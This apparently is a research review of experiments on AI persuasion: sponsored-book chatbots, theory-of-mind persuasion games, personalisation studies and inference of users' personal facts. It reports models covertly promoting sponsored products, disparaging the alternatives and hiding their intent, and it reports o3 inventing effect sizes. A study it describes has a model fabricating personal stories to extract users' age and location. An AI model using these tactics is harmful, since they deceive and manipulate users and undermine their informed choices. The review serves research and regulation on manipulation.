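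This fits what Akbulut and colleagues found, but the test was harsh because it measured the size of each change and ignored its direction. A participant who moved away from the chatbot's suggestion counted the same as one who accepted it. A good detector of manipulation would not necessarily predict the size of a change regardless of its direction. As the researchers say, a tool can be good at spotting manipulative language without predicting its effect on people.

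Four language models did better when the researchers asked them directly to predict each person's final rating. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, though the predictions were wrong by around 15 points on average. The researchers take this as evidence that a conversation contains clues to how much someone's belief will change. But the models were also given each person's starting rating, which helps predict the change by itself, since someone who starts at 95 can hardly go up. A comparison with predictions based only on the starting rating would show how much the conversation improved the predictions.

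The models' predictions were least accurate for conversations that combined a helpful hidden aim with facts about the user. The researchers suggest that harmful steering was more obvious and so easier to predict. If so, an automated monitor might be worst at judging influence its operator considers benign.

### Sponsored books

Commercial sponsorship is probably the most familiar hidden aim. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested it with 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks. Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real titles and chose one to receive after the study. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books shown to participants as sponsored.

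Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which showed them books in a row that they could swipe through. There were four versions of this chatbot:

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
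| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

If people had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 20%. Putting the sponsored books first made little difference, whether people searched or chatted, but telling the model to promote them more than doubled the rate. The five models did not differ significantly. The influence therefore came from the operator's instruction rather than from the chat format or one company's model.

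Salvi and colleagues also found that the models almost always praised sponsored books enthusiastically and often claimed that a book suited the particular reader. Outright fabrication was rare. The models played down the alternatives by attaching doubts and warnings to them or describing them flatly and briefly. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

Disparaging the alternatives had the strongest association with success. When the model raised more doubts about the other books or described them more dully, readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics, and some readers may have prompted more of these tactics by showing interest in a rival book. But if the link is even partly causal, a filter for the eight cues would miss much of what worked. A dull description of a good book contains no guilt,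 fear or false urgency, and a reader who sees only that description can't tell what the chatbot has left out.

### How much people valued the books

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. About a third kept the book, and the proportion did not differ significantly between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people, because those who had merely gone along with a sales pitch would have readily taken the money.

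That conclusion seems too strong. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet most people in every group gave theirs up for one dollar, so they can't have been very attached to their choices. A safer conclusion is that the persuasive chatbots left people no less attached to their books than the search page did.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. In the persuasive conditions, the proportion who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues call this modest, but only about a third had kept the book in the first place, so the number keeping it fell by roughly one in seven. The search group's decisions hardly changed. Some people evidently minded how the chatbot had influenced them, although the book itself was the same.

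It isn't clear that the chatbot harmed anyone by steering them to a sponsored book. A computer picked the sponsored title at random from five that matched the reader's request, so it may have suited them nearly as well as the others. A real sponsor might pay to promote a worse or more expensive product. But a company that could target the readers most likely to enjoy its book might have more influence and do less damage.

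### Labels and whether people noticed

Salvi and colleagues tested disclosure as a remedy. They warned one group that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled each of those products "Sponsored". People in this group were 5.7 percentage points less likely to choose a sponsored book than people given no warning or labels, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Labels may still help, since with groups of this size the result is compatible with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase. The comparison is also less reliable than one between groups recruited together, because the labelled and unlabelled versions ran in separate studies, in January and February 2026. Even on the reading most favourable to labels, the chatbot with labels was far more effective than the search page without them.

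The models' tactics suggest one reason. A "Sponsored" label gives readers grounds to be sceptical of the praise for that book, but not of the chatbot's doubts about the other four, which may be just as much a part of the promotion. Some models even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Akbulut and colleagues compared a chatbot that had a hidden aim with one-sided cards, and Sabour and colleagues compared such a chatbot with a neutral one. Neither team tested a chatbot that disclosed the same aim, so their experiments show that the aim changed people's choices but not how much of the change depended on hiding it. In the book experiment, telling people about the aim made at most a modest difference, so most of the effect may have come from ordinary salesmanship rather than secrecy.

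Few people noticed the promotion when nobody told them about it. Of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot, 22% said they had perceived any bias, and this fell to 15% when the model was told to hide its intentions. Those who did notice could usually name the promoted books. Even in the group with warnings and labels, accuracy in identifying the promoted books was only 35%, though anyone who reported no bias was scored as zero. That seems surprisingly low for labelled products, but some people may have regarded an openly sponsored recommendation as advertising rather than bias.

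When the chatbot hid its promotion, it sold about a third fewer sponsored books, mainly because it described the other books more fairly. It still sold far more sponsored books than a search page that placed them first. A company might accept the lower sales if it expected customers to punish it for obvious steering.

People who received harmful advice were not much more suspicious. In the purchase scenarios of Sabour and colleagues, 87% of participants found the chatbot with a hidden aim helpful, compared with 79% for the one with the list of tactics. When participants described the conversation in their own words, 13% of the first group and 29% of the second mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. The list of tactics therefore seems to have made the chatbot's motive easier to notice without making the chatbot more effective. In the scenarios about emotional problems, fewer than one person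 in ten mentioned such signs. These figures probably understate suspicion, since the researchers did not ask about it directly.

In the finance task run by Akbulut and colleagues, the chatbot's priority was to move participants' money into a particular fund. The researchers asked participants whether its main priority was to help them make the best decision. The average answer was 3.8 out of 5, whether or not the model had instructions to use manipulative cues.

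### What ethical limits leave out

Researchers are not allowed to seriously harm participants, so these experiments kept the stakes low. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, supplements and charities, and the most a participant could lose was a small bonus. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary purchases and problems. *The Hidden Puppet Master* left out extreme harms. In the book experiment, the worst outcome for a participant was getting a disappointing novel.

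The effects found in these experiments could grow or shrink when serious harm is at stake. Someone about to invest their savings may check the fund's record, ask a relative and sleep on it, which they have no reason to do for £1. Someone who is frightened about money may instead follow whatever an apparently impartial adviser recommends. An experiment with a £1 bonus can't show which reaction is more common.

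The people most at risk are the least likely to take part in these experiments. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition or was receiving treatment for one. This was sensible because some scenarios involved low self-esteem, but it would have excluded many people who turn to a chatbot with such problems. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception, and these people may have been more alert to it than the average shopper.

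Ethical limits also restrict how manipulative the chatbot can be. Akbulut and colleagues gave the model more aggressive instructions only in simulated conversations, where it could not upset anyone, so real people did not meet the most manipulative versions the researchers could have produced. All four teams also explained the deception to participants at the end, and Akbulut and colleagues made theirs pass a quiz on the explanation. This makes it almost impossible to measure how long the effects of an undiscovered manipulation last.

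These limits matter for regulation because European law prohibits manipulative AI only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An experiment designed to prevent such harm can't show directly that a product causes it.

Researchers could learn more by studying aims that companies have already given their chatbots. A shop whose assistant favours sponsored products could switch the promotion off for a random half of its customers, then compare how much each group spent, how much they returned and how often they complained. Nobody would face more manipulation than before, and customers would be spending their own money.

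## Tests of whether models use theory of mind to persuade

A salesperson who learns that a customer worries about unpredictable bills can focus on fixed prices. This takes theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and desires to others and use these to predict their behaviour. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. A chatbot might also work out what each customer thinks and choose its words accordingly, or it might recite arguments that work on most people. Most persuasion experiments can't distinguish the two, because they measure whether people changed their minds, not how the chatbot decided what to say.

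### The false-belief task

In the best-known test of theory of mind, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, someone moves the marble to a box. The person taking the test has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, since Sally falsely believes the marble is still there. Children begin to answer correctly at about age four.

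Language models do well on written theory of mind tests, including hard ones about what one character thinks another believes. GPT-4 outscored the average adult in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), though the order of the words "true" and "false" in a question could affect a model's answer. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) also found that models matched people on particular tasks but were not reliable in general. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* that rewording a question is less likely to mislead reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They think these models have become better at finding the right answer rather than gained a new kind of theory of mind.

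A person or a model can pass the Sally test without thinking about beliefs, by following the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, call this associative theory of mind because it links what someone has seen to what they will do. Causal theory of mind treats Sally's belief about the marble and her wish to have it as the causes of her search. Planning theory of mind uses that causal model to decide what to say or do to change her mind. For example, someone who wants Sally to open the box has to work out that she needs to hear that the marble was moved.

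The test also leaves out part of a persuader's job, which is to find out what the other person knows and wants, often by asking. The story already contains all the necessary facts about Sally.

### Why it should make a persuader stronger

Suppose an energy supplier offers a fixed tariff with steady payments and a £100 exit fee. A customer likes steady payments, doesn't know about the fee and plans to move house in the spring. A chatbot instructed to sign her up could ask about her plans, predict how she would react to each fact about the tariff, and mention only the facts that make her more likely to sign. It would mention the steady payments and leave out the fee, because she probably wouldn't sign if it listed every feature.

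*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) describes benefits of the same skill. Someone who types "Help me file my tax return" may want an adviser, a completed form or a lesson in tax, and an assistant with this skill could tell which would be more useful. It could also explain things at the right level and leave out what the user already knows. But the same assistant could leave out whatever would change the user's mind, and Street points out that users will struggle to spot such omissions. An assistant that predicts how its replies will make people feel may also please them at the expense of their longer-term goals. For example, it might never challenge the political biases of someone who wants to vote for the best candidate. Street also describes the risk of misreading a user, with the example of an assistant that takes a complaint about a boss as a wish to resign and sends a resignation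 email.

Street also cites evidence that better theory of mind helps people and machines achieve their goals. In simulated negotiations, agents that could reason about more layers of belief ("I think that you think that I think") beat agents that could reason about fewer, up to five layers. Studies of school bullying found that ringleaders had better theory of mind than their followers, their victims and the pupils who defended the victims.

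These results don't show that a persuader needs theory of mind. If one good argument for a fixed tariff works on nearly every customer, a chatbot can use it on everyone and gain little by asking about their plans.

### The MindGames task

Moore and colleagues built a game, MindGames, in which a persuader has to use theory of mind to win reliably. The persuader and a target exchange messages about three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal may raise, lower or not affect each of three things, such as the speed of AI development, safety and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. The persuader wins if the target ends up choosing the persuader's favourite.

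Suppose the persuader wants proposal A. The target gains a point for each rise in speed, safety or trust and loses a point for each fall. A raises speed, B raises speed and trust, and C raises trust but lowers safety. At first the target knows only that C raises trust.

| What the target knows | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C raises trust | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A raises speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | Tie between A and C |
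| Also that C lowers safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Everything | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

To win, the persuader has to reveal A's effect on speed and C's effect on safety, and say nothing about B. Talking only about A's merits leads to a tie, and revealing everything loses the game.

The right facts also depend on what the target values. If the target disliked speed, hearing that A raises speed would make A less appealing. The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the revealed version of the game, but has to find out in the hidden version.

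A persuader can occasionally win by luck. Of the nine facts, two win the game, two spoil it and five make no difference. If a persuader states a random fact six times, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

(7/9)⁶ × [1 − 2(6/7)⁶ + (5/7)⁶] = 0.22 × 0.34 = 7.5%

The first part is the chance of avoiding both facts that spoil the game, and the second is the chance of then stating both facts that win it. Stating more or fewer random facts gives worse odds.

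A persuader who wins in this example says only true things and leaves the target better off than with C but worse off than with B. Tarsney's definition would therefore not count this as manipulation, but Klenk's would, because the persuader picks facts only for their effect.

### Results against a rational bot

Moore and colleagues ran three experiments with different targets: a bot, people playing a role, and people with their own opinions. They compared human persuaders with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The table shows how often the humans and o3 won.

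| Target | Persuader | Mind hidden | Mind revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rational bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| People playing a role | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People playing a role | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own views | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own views | People | 37% | 54% |

The bot always chooses the best proposal based on the information it has, and keeps its earlier choice in a tie. It answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing, and rhetoric has no effect on it. When the bot's mental state was hidden, o3 did no better than chance, while people won 29% of their games. When the bot's mental state was revealed, o3 won about three times as often as people.

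In the hidden version, o3 stated an average of 5.3 facts per game and asked 4.7 questions about what the bot knew or valued. People stated 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 questions. In one game that Moore and colleagues reproduce, o3 argued for a proposal that would speed up AI development and increase public trust. It stated four facts before asking whether the bot valued either outcome, and the bot disliked both. o3 then invented sizes for the effects to argue that its proposal was still the best, but the bot ignored them.

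The people were not especially good at the game either. Some won every time, but many never won. Seeing the bot's mental states did not help them, and they kept asking it questions whose answers were on the screen. The experiment therefore shows that some people can plan in this way, but not that most people can do so easily.

The human results came from an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), which tested o1-preview, an older OpenAI reasoning model. o1-preview also did well when the bot's mind was revealed and poorly when it was hidden. The researchers then changed the hidden version to see what would help. The model's success rate rose from about 20% to 60% after it had seen an example of a winning game, and to 80% when it had to choose on every turn between asking a question and stating a fact. A hint that it might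 want to ask about the target's preferences did not help.

Each of these variants had only 20 games, but they suggest that o1-preview could use a target's answers well and that its main weakness was not asking questions. Moore and colleagues argue that knowing what to ask is an essential part of theory of mind, because a player has to realise that the other player may know and want different things. That seems right, but a developer could probably correct a habit of not asking more easily than an inability to reason about other minds.

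### Results against people

In the second experiment, people replaced the bot as the targets of persuasion. The researchers told these targets what to value, gave them the same partial information the bot had, and paid them a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. Human persuaders won about as often as they had against the bot, or slightly more. When the targets' mental states were hidden from the persuader, o3's win rate rose from 6% against the bot to 51% against people, although it asked fewer than one question in every two games. Its lead over human persuaders could be due to chance when mental states were hidden, but probably not when they were revealed.

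To see why people were easier to persuade than the rational bot, Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen after reading the same messages. When the persuader was not shown the target's mental state, the bot would have picked the persuader's proposal in only 2% of games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person.

The example with three proposals shows one way this could happen. If the persuader says only that A raises speed, A and C are tied and the bot stays with C. A person may switch to A as a favour to the other player, seeing no harm in it. C has a drawback that the person hasn't heard about, so the switch leaves them better off. In the experiment, people's choices were better than the bot's in 19% of games and almost never worse, so o3 was not winning by confusing them.

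People also revealed what they valued without being prompted, for instance by asking which option was best for the environment. This reduced the need for theory of mind, because the persuader did not have to ask for the information.

In the third experiment, the targets followed their own opinions, which the researchers estimated from a survey. Persuaders could now also try to change what the targets cared about. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. In the revealed version, where persuaders could see some of the target's survey answers, o3 won 94% of its games.

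That figure comes from 17 wins in 18 games. The researchers excluded games in which the target's first choice did not fit their stated values, because it would be unclear what the persuader had to change. This removed about half of the completed games in the second experiment and 61% in the third. In the third, it removed 75% of o3's games but 49% of those with human persuaders. The targets made these first choices before reading any messages, so o3 cannot have caused the difference. However, the exclusions left very few games and may have left different kinds of people in each group.

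When the researchers put the excluded games back, o3 still beat human persuaders in the revealed version, but the difference between o3's results in the revealed and hidden versions was no longer statistically significant. The second comparison is more important for judging whether theory of mind helps, because it shows what the same persuader gained from knowing the target's views.

### Other explanations for the results

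Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without planning theory of mind, but they acknowledge that its failure against the bot could have other causes. The hidden version also requires a player to plan several steps ahead and keep track of many facts. Unlike the bot, people in conversation normally offer relevant information, and a model trained on human conversations may rely on this. GPT-4o classified whether each message to the bot contained a fact or a question, and may have misclassified some.

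The second experiment also leaves open whether o3 can plan. Its messages would hardly ever have persuaded the bot, but neither would those of human persuaders. People had shown some ability to plan against the bot, so they probably did not bother to do so with targets who were easier to persuade, and o3 may not have either. The results are better evidence that persuaders did not need to plan much than that o3 was unable to.

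It is also unclear what o3 relied on instead. In all three hidden versions, it stated about twice as many facts per game as human persuaders did, which fits the earlier finding that chatbots that make more claims tend to be more persuasive. But there were only nine facts, so it could not overwhelm anyone with information as it might in an ordinary conversation. It may have used familiar arguments about the topic, or picked up cues from what people volunteered.

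### Knowing what someone believes and using it

A model can correctly answer a question about someone's beliefs and then fail to use that answer when predicting or judging the person's behaviour. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 1,147 very short stories. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy crisps inside and takes it to the supermarket checkout. The researchers asked the models whether Mary knew about the mould and whether she would pay for the can or report the mould. They also told the models that she had paid and asked whether this was reasonable.

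In updated results, GPT-5 was right 98.5% of the time about what characters knew, but only 64.4% about what they would do and 40.0% about whether their behaviour was reasonable. Guessing would give 50% on each question, so the 40.0% score suggests GPT-5 often judged characters by what the reader knew. GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake about a neighbour who sees a woman carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Even after reasoning step by step, it predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control.

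Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its earlier answer about what a character knew raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour from 67% to 97%. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made almost no difference.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, ask whether models that fail to connect beliefs with behaviour are unable to do so or just don't do so unprompted. They tested three fairly small open models. Llama 3.1 8B recognised what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised this to 63.2%, and a little extra training on an answered example raised it to 69.7%. Putting a worked example in the prompt instead also improved its predictions, but worsened its judgements of whether behaviour was reasonable. The model could therefore do much better than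 it usually did, but it still made many mistakes with help, and the researchers do not rule out that it lacks some of the necessary ability.

### Changing beliefs through actions

An AI system that can act as well as talk could change what people believe by controlling what they see. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) tested this in a simulated world of rooms, objects and characters. To make Sally believe that a marble is in the basket when it is in the box, a model could bring her into the room, put the marble in the basket, send her out and then move it to the box. Harder tasks combined several goals or involved one character's beliefs about another's beliefs.

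Six models and 40 people attempted 600 tasks, with each person doing 15. The models also did a question-and-answer version of every task, in which the events had already happened and the model had to say who believed what. The table shows how four of the models did on tasks involving false beliefs.

| Model | Answered all the questions correctly | Produced the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
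| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

The other two models, both older versions of Claude Haiku, failed almost every task of this kind. GPT-5 was the only model that beat the human participants, although people's results varied less between settings such as a hotel and a wedding. GPT-5 also succeeded by acting in 74 cases where it had answered the matching questions wrong. This suggests that a question-and-answer test could underestimate a model's ability as well as overestimate it.

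People and models found it easier to produce true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for safety, but producing false beliefs may simply be the harder task. To produce a true belief, a model only has to let a character see what is there, whereas a false belief requires hiding something at the right moment. The difference was also much smaller for GPT-5 than for some of the other models.

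The characters went wherever the model sent them and had no desires. The model also knew from the start which beliefs it had to produce. These tasks therefore resemble the revealed version of MindGames more than the hidden one. They show that GPT-5 could plan how to change a belief, but not that it could find out what a stranger wanted and use that knowledge to persuade them.

### Training a persuader to anticipate objections

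If models do not reliably use what they know about other minds, a developer can build that step into the system. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) did this with two small open models. The persuader first lists three likely objections to the claim it has to defend. Before each reply, it sees a separate program's estimates of how strongly the target agrees with each objection. Training rewards the persuader when the target's agreement with its claim increases.

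The targets were also language models. Each one rated the claim and its opposite from 0 to 4, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score:

agreement = 0.5 + (rating of the claim − rating of its opposite) ÷ 8

A target that gave the claim a 3 and its opposite a 1 would score 75 out of 100. The researchers measured how much this score rose over three turns each.

| Persuader | Based on Qwen 2.5 | Based on Llama 3.2 |
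|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.8 points | 12.4 points |
| Trained by reward alone | 14.6 points | 21.8 points |
| Trained with ToMAP | 17.5 points | 24.4 points |

GPT-4o, a much larger model, averaged 12.5 points. ToMAP added just under 3 points to ordinary reward training with both Qwen and Llama, though most of Llama's improvement came from the reward training. ToMAP's advantage grew in longer conversations. After ten turns, Qwen trained with ToMAP was more than 10 points ahead of Qwen trained by reward alone, which had begun to repeat itself.

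The predictions were of little use without training. When Han and colleagues gave them to the untrained Qwen model, it became no more persuasive. GPT-4o gained about 1.5 points, but it gained slightly more from a prompt that told it to think for longer. Against the target model used in training, a version of ToMAP that listed objections without estimating the target's views did worse than reward training alone. The improvement seems to have come from estimating which objections the particular target took seriously and training the model to use those estimates.

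ToMAP shows that predicting a target's views can make a persuader more effective, at least when the target is another language model. Human readers agreed with the targets' own ratings 78% of the time, but they judged only what attitude the target had expressed, and the arguments might not have persuaded the readers themselves. The program that estimates attitudes has learned to link certain text with certain opinions. This is closer to associative theory of mind than to a causal model of why someone holds an opinion, though it may be enough for persuasion.

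### Is theory of mind necessary or helpful?

Persuading people does not seem to require planning theory of mind. In the second MindGames experiment, o3 won about half its games when its targets' mental states were hidden, though it asked hardly any questions. It may still have had some idea of what its targets thought, since they told it some of what they wanted. A persuader who pays attention to such remarks may not need a detailed model of the other person's mind.

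It is unproven whether theory of mind helps in persuading people. The clearest benefits appeared when the targets were a bot or other language models. When the targets were people, seeing what they knew and valued made no reliable difference to human persuaders' success in either experiment. It made no reliable difference to o3's success in the second experiment, and its apparent benefit to o3 in the third depended on which games the researchers excluded. Information about the listener also added little in the much larger political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but those models may have been unable to use the information, as the untrained models in the ToMAP study were.

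A better test would have a persuader trained like ToMAP talk to people, with its predictions about them switched off in a random half of the conversations. Moore and colleagues suggest that planning may matter more with people who think carefully about what they hear. For instance, a customer who has already considered and rejected the usual arguments for a fixed tariff might be persuaded only by someone who finds out why.

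The newest model in these experiments came out in 2025. Current models may be much better at finding out what people want, so o3's failure against the bot is weak evidence about what a chatbot can do today. Its success with people is less likely to go out of date, because newer models do not make people harder to persuade. A developer should therefore not treat a poor score on a theory-of-mind test as a sign that a model is unpersuasive.

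## Experiments that give the model facts about its target

Salespeople and political campaigns try to learn about the people they approach because they expect tailored arguments to work better. Fitting a message to facts about an individual is called personalisation, or often microtargeting in political research. It used to be expensive because someone had to profile each person and write each version, but a language model can do both in seconds.

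Studies of personalisation often fail to separate three steps: getting facts about a person, inferring more from what they say, and fitting the pitch to both. For example, an energy supplier's chatbot may have access to records showing that a customer is 71. It may infer from her remark about a new stairlift that someone in the house has trouble walking. It then has to fit its pitch to this information, perhaps by talking about a warm house rather than a clever app. A persuader can have the facts and still fail to fit the pitch to them, as many people did in MindGames when the target's views were on their screens.

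*Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasive dialogue, includes examples of a persuader using both stated and inferred facts about a client. In one conversation, a client mentions being a "lab tech", and the persuader appeals to a scientific way of thinking. In another, a client complains that protest blocks traffic and bothers their friends. The persuader infers that this client cares about practical effects, so it switches from abstract principles to what protests achieve. Most experiments with people have tested only facts that researchers give the model.

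### Single messages

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages to match people's psychological profiles. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 people in total, these messages were more influential than ones ChatGPT had not personalised. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (2026) summarises the usual explanation, which is that messages matching someone's personality or values seem more relevant and make them think about themselves.

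*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with real ads. The researchers chose ten political ads from Facebook and used a language model to score how well each would appeal to people open to new experiences. They asked 440 people, and later another 804, to rate the ads. People rated an ad as more persuasive when its score was close to their own openness. But someone may call an ad persuasive because they already agree with it, so these ratings don't show that the ads changed anyone's mind.

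In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) put participants' details into GPT-4's prompt and had it write political messages for them in real time. The messages were persuasive, but the personalised ones had no detectable advantage over the generic ones. Teeny and Matz warned in a letter that this did not prove generative AI can't personalise effectively. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed. They had tested one model with one prompting method, and thought their result might be a lower bound. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that customised messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

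### Debates with GPT-4

The best-known result in favour of personalisation comes from a debating experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They asked 900 Americans for their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. A computer then gave each person a topic, a side and an opponent, who was either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the six facts. Each debate had four minutes for opening arguments, three for rebuttals and three for conclusions. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

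The table shows the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent's side after a debate, relative to an ordinary debate between two people.

| Opponent | Difference in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without the facts | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Person with the facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with the facts to a person without them, so it combines the effect of the facts with the effect of debating GPT-4. Dividing one odds ratio by the other isolates the effect of the facts:

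1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.49

The facts therefore raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07), so they could have helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all. These figures come from an *Author Correction* that Salvi and colleagues published in September 2026. The original paper had described the difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04) because of a calculation error.

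Another figure from the paper is easy to misread. Salvi and colleagues report that GPT-4 with the facts was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, leaving aside cases where the two were equally persuasive. This is the same result in another form:

1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

It doesn't mean that 64% of participants changed their minds. People in the other three conditions tended to move towards the side they had argued for. Only GPT-4 with the facts tended to move them towards its side. In a simpler analysis, its lead over human opponents was 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Part of that lead arose because people who debated humans tended to move away from their opponent's side.

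The corrected paper still concludes that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than people did. That conclusion requires evidence that the facts helped GPT-4 more than they helped human debaters, but neither gained a statistically significant advantage from them. The humans also had to read the facts and work out how to use them under the same time limit.

If the facts did help, GPT-4's writing style was probably not the reason, because it was much the same with and without them. Salvi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 raised different issues when it had the facts. In a debate about school uniforms, for instance, it might bring up the cost of clothes if its opponent was out of work.

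Other researchers have wrongly treated the 81.2% figure as a measure of how much personal data adds to persuasion. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as the advantage over "a persuader operating without personalization data" and describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive. Every persuasive text in the paper's own experiment was personalised, so the experiment could not have revealed the error.

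### The largest direct comparison

The 2025 *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation on a much larger scale and in three ways:

- They added the participant's initial rating of the issue, and the participant's own explanation of it, to the model's prompt.
- They trained models on conversations accompanied by this information and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party.
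- They gave the same information to the reward model that chose among the chatbot's draft replies.

Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any experiment. The average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personal information contributed about a twentieth as much as the whole conversation.

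This is the strongest evidence on the question, at least for politics. It comes from comparing models that had the facts with models that did not, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a large average benefit from these methods. The models also had more information than GPT-4 had in the debates, because they were given each participant's views and the reasons for them.

### What could reconcile the results

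The studies disagree much less when a model given facts about its target is compared with the same kind of model without them. A small real benefit would fit the *Science* study, and smaller experiments would often miss it, as those by Hackenburg and Margetts and by Argyle and colleagues may have. It would also fit the debates, where the corrected interval runs from a slight disadvantage to a large advantage. The results of Matz and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a small benefit, but the kind of information used may explain them. A customer's age is a poor guide to whether she minds unpredictable bills, and a personality profile might be a better one.

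The topic may matter too. Facts about the target may help more in selling a holiday, where the best pitch depends on whether the buyer likes museums or beaches, than in arguing for a policy, where one argument may work best on nearly everyone. Salvi and colleagues grouped their debate topics by how strongly people felt about them. Their 2024 working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, gives the future of the penny as an example of a topic that arouses weak opinions and race in college admissions as an example of one that arouses strong opinions. GPT-4 with the facts clearly beat human opponents on topics with weak or moderate opinions. On topics with strong opinions, its estimated advantage was 64.2%, but the interval ran from −14.7% to +216.1%. This result is too uncertain to show that personalisation stops working when people care about an issue, and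 the comparison was again with humans rather than with GPT-4 without the facts.

A model without a profile can still learn about the other person during a conversation. Someone who opposes a new road will usually say why within a turn or two, so knowing the reason beforehand saves the model one question. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of knowing things in advance, not the benefit of fitting replies to the person, which both versions of the chatbot could do.

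If this explanation is right, facts about the reader should help more in a single message than in a conversation, because the writer gets no replies to learn from. Matz and colleagues did find an advantage for personalised messages, but the two political studies did not, so the format can't be the whole explanation either.

These experiments had to assign people to conditions at random, so they did not test whether personal facts help a persuader decide whom to approach and when. A company could use such facts to find the customers most likely to give in, or to reach them on a bad day. It might gain far more from this than from rewording its pitch.

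### What a model can work out for itself

A chatbot can also gather facts without a questionnaire. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) used a prompt that told a model to play a guessing game about where a user lived, their age and their sex. The model had to respond to the user's opening remark with a made-up personal experience and then ask a subtle follow-up question. If the user complained about a late tram, for example, the model might invent a story about its own journey to work and ask whether the user's commute was always so crowded. At the end, it had to reason through the clues and give its top three guesses for each fact.

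People may lie when asked such questions. AISI tested whether models could infer a personal fact about someone who might be lying about it. The test covered 35 models and 5,060 conversations, and AISI lists inference among the abilities its research has demonstrated. If the conversations were split equally, each model had about 145, which would give its success rate a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points, so the test is better for judging what models can do in general than for ranking them. Gausen also describes games with 16,000 people in which AI systems were better than humans at extracting secret information.

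A false answer may therefore protect people less than they expect. A customer who suspects that older people get worse offers might say she is twenty years younger, then mention her pension, her grandchildren and the year she bought the house, which could reveal her approximate age.

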